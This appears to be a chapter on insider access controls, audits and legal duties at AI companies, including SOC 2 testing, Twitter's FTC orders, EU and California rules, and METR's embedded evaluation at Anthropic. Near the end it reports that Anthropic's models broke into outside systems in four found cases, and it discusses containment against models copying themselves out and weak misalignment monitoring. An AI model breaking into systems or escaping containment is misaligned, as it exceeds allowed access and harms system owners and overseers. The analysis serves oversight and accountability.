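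Flynt's detectors also read staff messages for changes in mood. The simulated disgruntled employee wrote passive-aggressive messages, while Jax kept his deliberately neutral. Eight of the ten models treated both as signs of a threat. None treated an innocent employee's mood as evidence against them in this small test, but in a real office people's moods also change for innocent reasons, such as a divorce or a lost argument about a project. If detectors treat both complaining and going quiet as suspicious, unhappy employees can't avoid suspicion.

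This kind of monitoring could also reduce security. An employee who expects software to flag a complaint as disloyalty may not report a weakness, and OpenAI's staff had to send their executives some unwelcome warnings. Recording who opened a customer's conversation or copied a weights file is much easier to justify, because it monitors access to the asset rather than the employee's state of mind.

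Companies can make monitoring less harmful to staff by telling them what is recorded and asking for an explanation before accusing anyone. They should also log what the monitoring team looks up and have someone outside the team check those logs. A team that can see every file its colleagues open could use that access to look for someone who spoke to a reporter. TikTok's parent company used an audit team to track journalists.

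## Outside audits and legal duties

The executives who control a company's access rules, logs and monitoring team can also block investigations of complaints. An outside auditor, whose salary doesn't depend on those executives, compares a written rule with a list of the accounts it covers and evidence of what happened to those accounts, then reports the result. Companies readily supply the rule, but disputes arise over whether the list is complete, who picks the evidence and who can read the result.

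### What the certificates cover

Companies that buy AI services usually ask for a SOC 2 Type II report or an ISO 27001 certificate. SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. An accounting firm examines the provider's controls and gives its opinion in a report, which customers normally read under a confidentiality agreement. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. ISO 42001, published in 2023, is the equivalent for AI systems.

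| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The company, which must include security and may add four other categories, such as privacy | The company, which must justify leaving out any of 93 reference controls | The company, with 38 reference controls |
| What the auditor samples | Individual cases of each control | Records, interviews and sites | Similar evidence about AI policies, data and impact assessments |
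| Period | Usually 3 to 12 months | Three-year certificate with yearly visits | Three-year certificate with yearly visits |
| What a clean result doesn't show | That systems outside the scope are safe, or that nobody misused valid access | That every control worked every day | That a model is safe, or that few staff can reach it |

A company can limit a SOC 2 report to its API and its business chat product. The report can then be accurate and still leave out the research cluster that holds the unreleased weights. Customers should read the description of the system before the auditor's opinion. They should also look for suppliers that the company has "carved out", because the auditor didn't test those suppliers' controls.

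The auditor mostly tests whether the company followed its own rules. Suppose those rules let any support agent search all conversations with a manager's approval. If an agent gets approval and reads a former partner's chats, that search passes the test. An auditor might object that the rule is too loose, but has much weaker grounds for doing so than for objecting when someone has broken a rule.

### Testing the removal of leavers' accounts

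Suppose a company promises to disable an employee's account within 24 hours of the employee's last day. A SOC 2 auditor could test that promise like this:

1. The auditor gets a list of everyone who left during the period, watches someone produce it from the personnel system, and compares it with payroll to see whether names are missing.
2. The auditor, not the company, picks a sample. For a control that operates this often, 25 cases is a common number.
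3. For each person, the auditor compares the leaving date with the time at which the login system disabled the account.
4. If one account stayed open for nine days, the auditor records an exception, asks why it happened and may check whether anyone used the account in the meantime.

The auditor can list that exception and still give a favourable opinion on the controls as a whole, so someone who reads only the opinion won't learn about the nine days.

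The sample can also miss the problem. If three of 300 leavers kept working accounts, the chance that a sample of 25 includes none of them is

275/300 × 274/299 × 273/298 ≈ 77%

Software could compare all 300 leavers with all open accounts in a few seconds, so for this control there is little excuse for sampling.

Checking every name on a list of departed staff can still miss access that should have been removed. Contractors often don't appear in the personnel system, and the list omits an employee who moved from research to sales but kept the old permissions. An engineer's API key can also keep working after their login is closed on time. To find such cases, an auditor has to start from the accounts and keys that work today and ask who is responsible for each one.

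### What Twitter's assessors missed

Companies choose whether to get certified, but the FTC can order a company that settles a case to have its security assessed by an outsider. Twitter has had two such orders. Hackers twice gained administrative control of its service in 2009, and the FTC alleged that almost all of its employees had such control. The resulting 2011 order required Twitter to run a security programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for ten years.

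Between 2013 and 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then also used them to target advertising. The practice affected more than 140 million people. The public learned of it from Twitter rather than through an assessment. The July 2020 takeover of famous accounts also happened while the order was in force. In 2022, Peiter Zatko, the company's former head of security, alleged that about half of its staff still had access to live systems. Twitter called his claims a false narrative.

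Outside assessment failed at Facebook as well as Twitter. Facebook's assessor found its privacy controls effective in a report covering 2015 to 2017, when the company still had trouble accounting for the data that developers had taken. Older FTC orders let assessors rely heavily on what management told them, and an assessor asked to examine a security programme might never look at how the advertising team used phone numbers.

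In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million and accept a stricter 20-year order. The order requires the company to limit employees' access to users' data. The FTC must approve the assessor, who has to identify the evidence behind each finding and can't rely solely on management's word. The order is an improvement, but in 2023 the company, by then called X, asked a court for relief from it. X cited testimony by a partner at Ernst & Young, its former assessor, who had felt that the FTC expected a particular result. The court denied the request.

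The best evidence that the FTC's order worked comes from Twitter's employees more than from its assessors. In December 2022 Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, told staff to give an outside journalist full access to the company's systems. According to a later letter to Congress from the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, long-serving security employees intervened because they feared breaching the order. Employees looked things up for the visiting writers, who never got direct access. An internal policy would hardly have given those employees the same protection, because Musk could have changed it.

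### Duties in the EU and California

No law requires an AI company to hold a SOC 2 report, but two sets of rules now in force address who can access model weights.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the systems they run on. The European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking this rule since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

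The code's security chapter asks a company to state which attackers it intends to stop, and insiders have to be among them. For unreleased weights, the recommended measures include:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- explicit permission for each person and program with access, reviewed at least every six months
- background checks on employees and contractors who have access or could reasonably get it
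- training in how to recognise insider threats
- isolated environments that stop a model from copying itself out.

A company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same aim. This makes sense because companies' computer systems differ widely, but the Commission must then judge whether the replacement is as good. The listed measures concern model weights, so this chapter does little to stop someone from reading customers' conversations, although doing so breaks European data protection law.

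California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or changes by insiders or outsiders. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains unclear what counts as violating one's own framework. A vague framework is also harder to violate, so the penalty gives companies a reason to include less detail.

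Under the EU code, a company should report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. In California, unauthorised access to weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. If an employee copied a model to a private disk without causing death or injury, the company might have to report it to the EU but not to California.

SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. An earlier draft would have required one each year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law relies more on employees to report problems. A company may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and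 send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

"Covered" employees are those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a safety researcher but not a support agent who sees a colleague reading celebrities' chats, although other Californian law protects employees who report illegal conduct to the authorities. Contractors are in an even weaker position. An outside evaluator such as METR isn't on the law's list of recipients, so the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October couldn't rely on this part of SB 53 merely because METR was investigating a real incident.

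### Proof that containment works

Stelling and colleagues, who mostly work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies, graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. One group of criteria covers "containment", meaning security that stops people from stealing a model and stops a model from copying itself out.

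Amazon received 74% for its description of containment measures, which ran to nearly three pages and named particular encryption standards. xAI received zero because it wrote only that it had appropriate standards. Amazon scored lower, at 50%, for proof that the measures are sufficient, which it supported by applying formal methods (mathematical checks of software) to some of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got 25% for testing their measures, and eight of the 12 companies got 10% or less.

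Outsiders rarely check companies' containment claims. Of the 12 companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for outside verification of containment, and both scored 25%. OpenAI required independent security audits for models at its "High" level of capability but gave no detail for the more dangerous "Critical" level. Anthropic referred to planned audits without making them mandatory. All 12 companies scored zero on whether they had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

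A company can't prove that its security is sufficient until it has defined what counts as sufficient. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, gave the best definition: even a state-sponsored attacker would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Google DeepMind tied its models to RAND's security levels. OpenAI scored 10% on this criterion because it gave no threshold.

These grades measure what companies wrote by late 2025, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework may not reflect practice. A company could have excellent security and publish nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. That would be reasonable if someone outside the company had seen the evidence, but the frameworks gave little assurance that anyone outside had.

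### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and make sure the models don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it, and an independent board committee receives their reports.

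The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists two: each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board committee's meeting by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

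The auditors arrive a month before the standards they will presumably audit against, which the companies themselves are to adopt. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord concerns what models do, so a company could keep every promise in it without an auditor ever asking which employees can open conversations or copy weights. An auditor who wanted to know whether a model could reach the wrong systems would have to look at the permissions of the agents and test environments, which might bring account access into the audit.

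Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise, one with a rigorous audit and the other with a narrow check by the firm that designed its controls. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation, which would bring more work to firms like Schellman, the accredited AI assurance provider she runs. She also praises a new product from the AICPA and the AI certification company AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. But the gap she describes exists regardless of who profits from filling it, and frequent retesting suits systems that change every few weeks.

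The safety commitments between the White House and major AI developers carry no penalties. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability and regulation, along with an end to the race between companies, would reduce the harm to Americans.

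The government argues that outsiders struggle to get into such complex models and that cooperation works better than rules. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president also defended this preference for working with the companies. The argument has some merit. Congress had reached an impasse, whereas the six companies accepted dates within about two months, and the accord leaves room for its measures to become law later. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force also took a sterner tone in October, telling companies to disclose incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

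The task force would be unlikely to notice such a failure if the company chooses the auditor, sets the scope and decides what to publish. Twitter's assessors missed a great deal even though a legal order backed their work.

### METR inside Anthropic

An auditor with enough access to be useful also holds a privileged account. The best-documented case at an AI company is Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the non-profit that also investigated OpenAI's agents. METR was assessing risks from AI models and from the automation of research, not auditing who could read customer data, but its access raises the same questions as any auditor's.

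On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

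In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that 1.3 or three times wouldn't have been surprising. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions and listed the important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

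METR says that much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Readers can't tell whether another analyst with the same documents would have settled on 1.3 or 3, so they have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what the private documents added. The redacted *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic published in August said AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic's staff were. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were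 low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Withheld evidence matters particularly for judging controls, as a separate review shows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

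Redaction doesn't always deprive readers of this much. Four companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and except where METR noted otherwise, it had seen no non-public information that was important to its conclusions. That study concerned AI agents acting without permission inside companies, while the autumn study concerned the pace of Anthropic's research, which competitors would pay to know, so some secrecy was legitimate. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on an earlier Anthropic report, noted that METR had not examined whether leaving out the non-public evidence was appropriate. A second reviewer with no stake in the conclusions could examine that if given both versions of a report, which Anthropic had already supplied for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

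### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

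These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but it has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) released a review finding that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, along with an updated review after Anthropic planned changes. The prospect of METR's scrutiny was also useful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic's staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

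An evaluator also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its API keys and ran up a substantial bill on public models. In May others probed its systems and tried to get internal data through an address that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Outside evaluators should have named accounts, hardware keys and access that ends on a set date, like any other privileged user. Having them work on the company's equipment makes theft harder, but it also lets the company see which files they open. A manager who learns that METR has been reading about a test can prepare an explanation or a better example. Someone has to log the evaluators' access, but those logs should go to security staff who don't work for the teams under review.

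### From outputs to internals

Much outside testing of AI models needs only an account for sending prompts and reading the answers. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that such testing misses a good deal, because testers who can examine a model's inner workings or its developer's documents can find faults that prompts don't reveal. An audit of access rights would miss even more if it relied on prompts alone.

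| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether an unapproved account gets refusals; whether a revoked key stops working | Everything about staff access |
| Documents and samples from the company | Whether written rules match the evidence supplied | Accounts and exceptions missing from the company's lists |
| Internal systems and staff | Actual permissions, complete logs, and the shortcuts that engineers use | Whatever leaves no record and nobody mentions |

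Auditors can learn from interviews why people bypass the normal approval process, which the systems can't show. An engineer may explain that everyone uses the emergency override because normal approval takes an hour. An auditor who reads only the approval log would see few requests, all in order.

Auditors with deeper access learn more, but the public can often check less of what they find. Hardly anyone can repeat METR's work, unlike a test on a model's outputs, which anyone with an account can repeat. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees a more basic problem, that AI companies don't yet make claims about the risk of losing control of AI in a form anyone can cleanly verify.

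Claims about accounts are easier to check and publish. "We disable leavers' accounts within 24 hours" is either true or false for each leaver, and a company could publish the result for its whole staff without helping a competitor. It could likewise publish the number of people who can copy weights without a second person's approval, although a very careful company might give a range.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.
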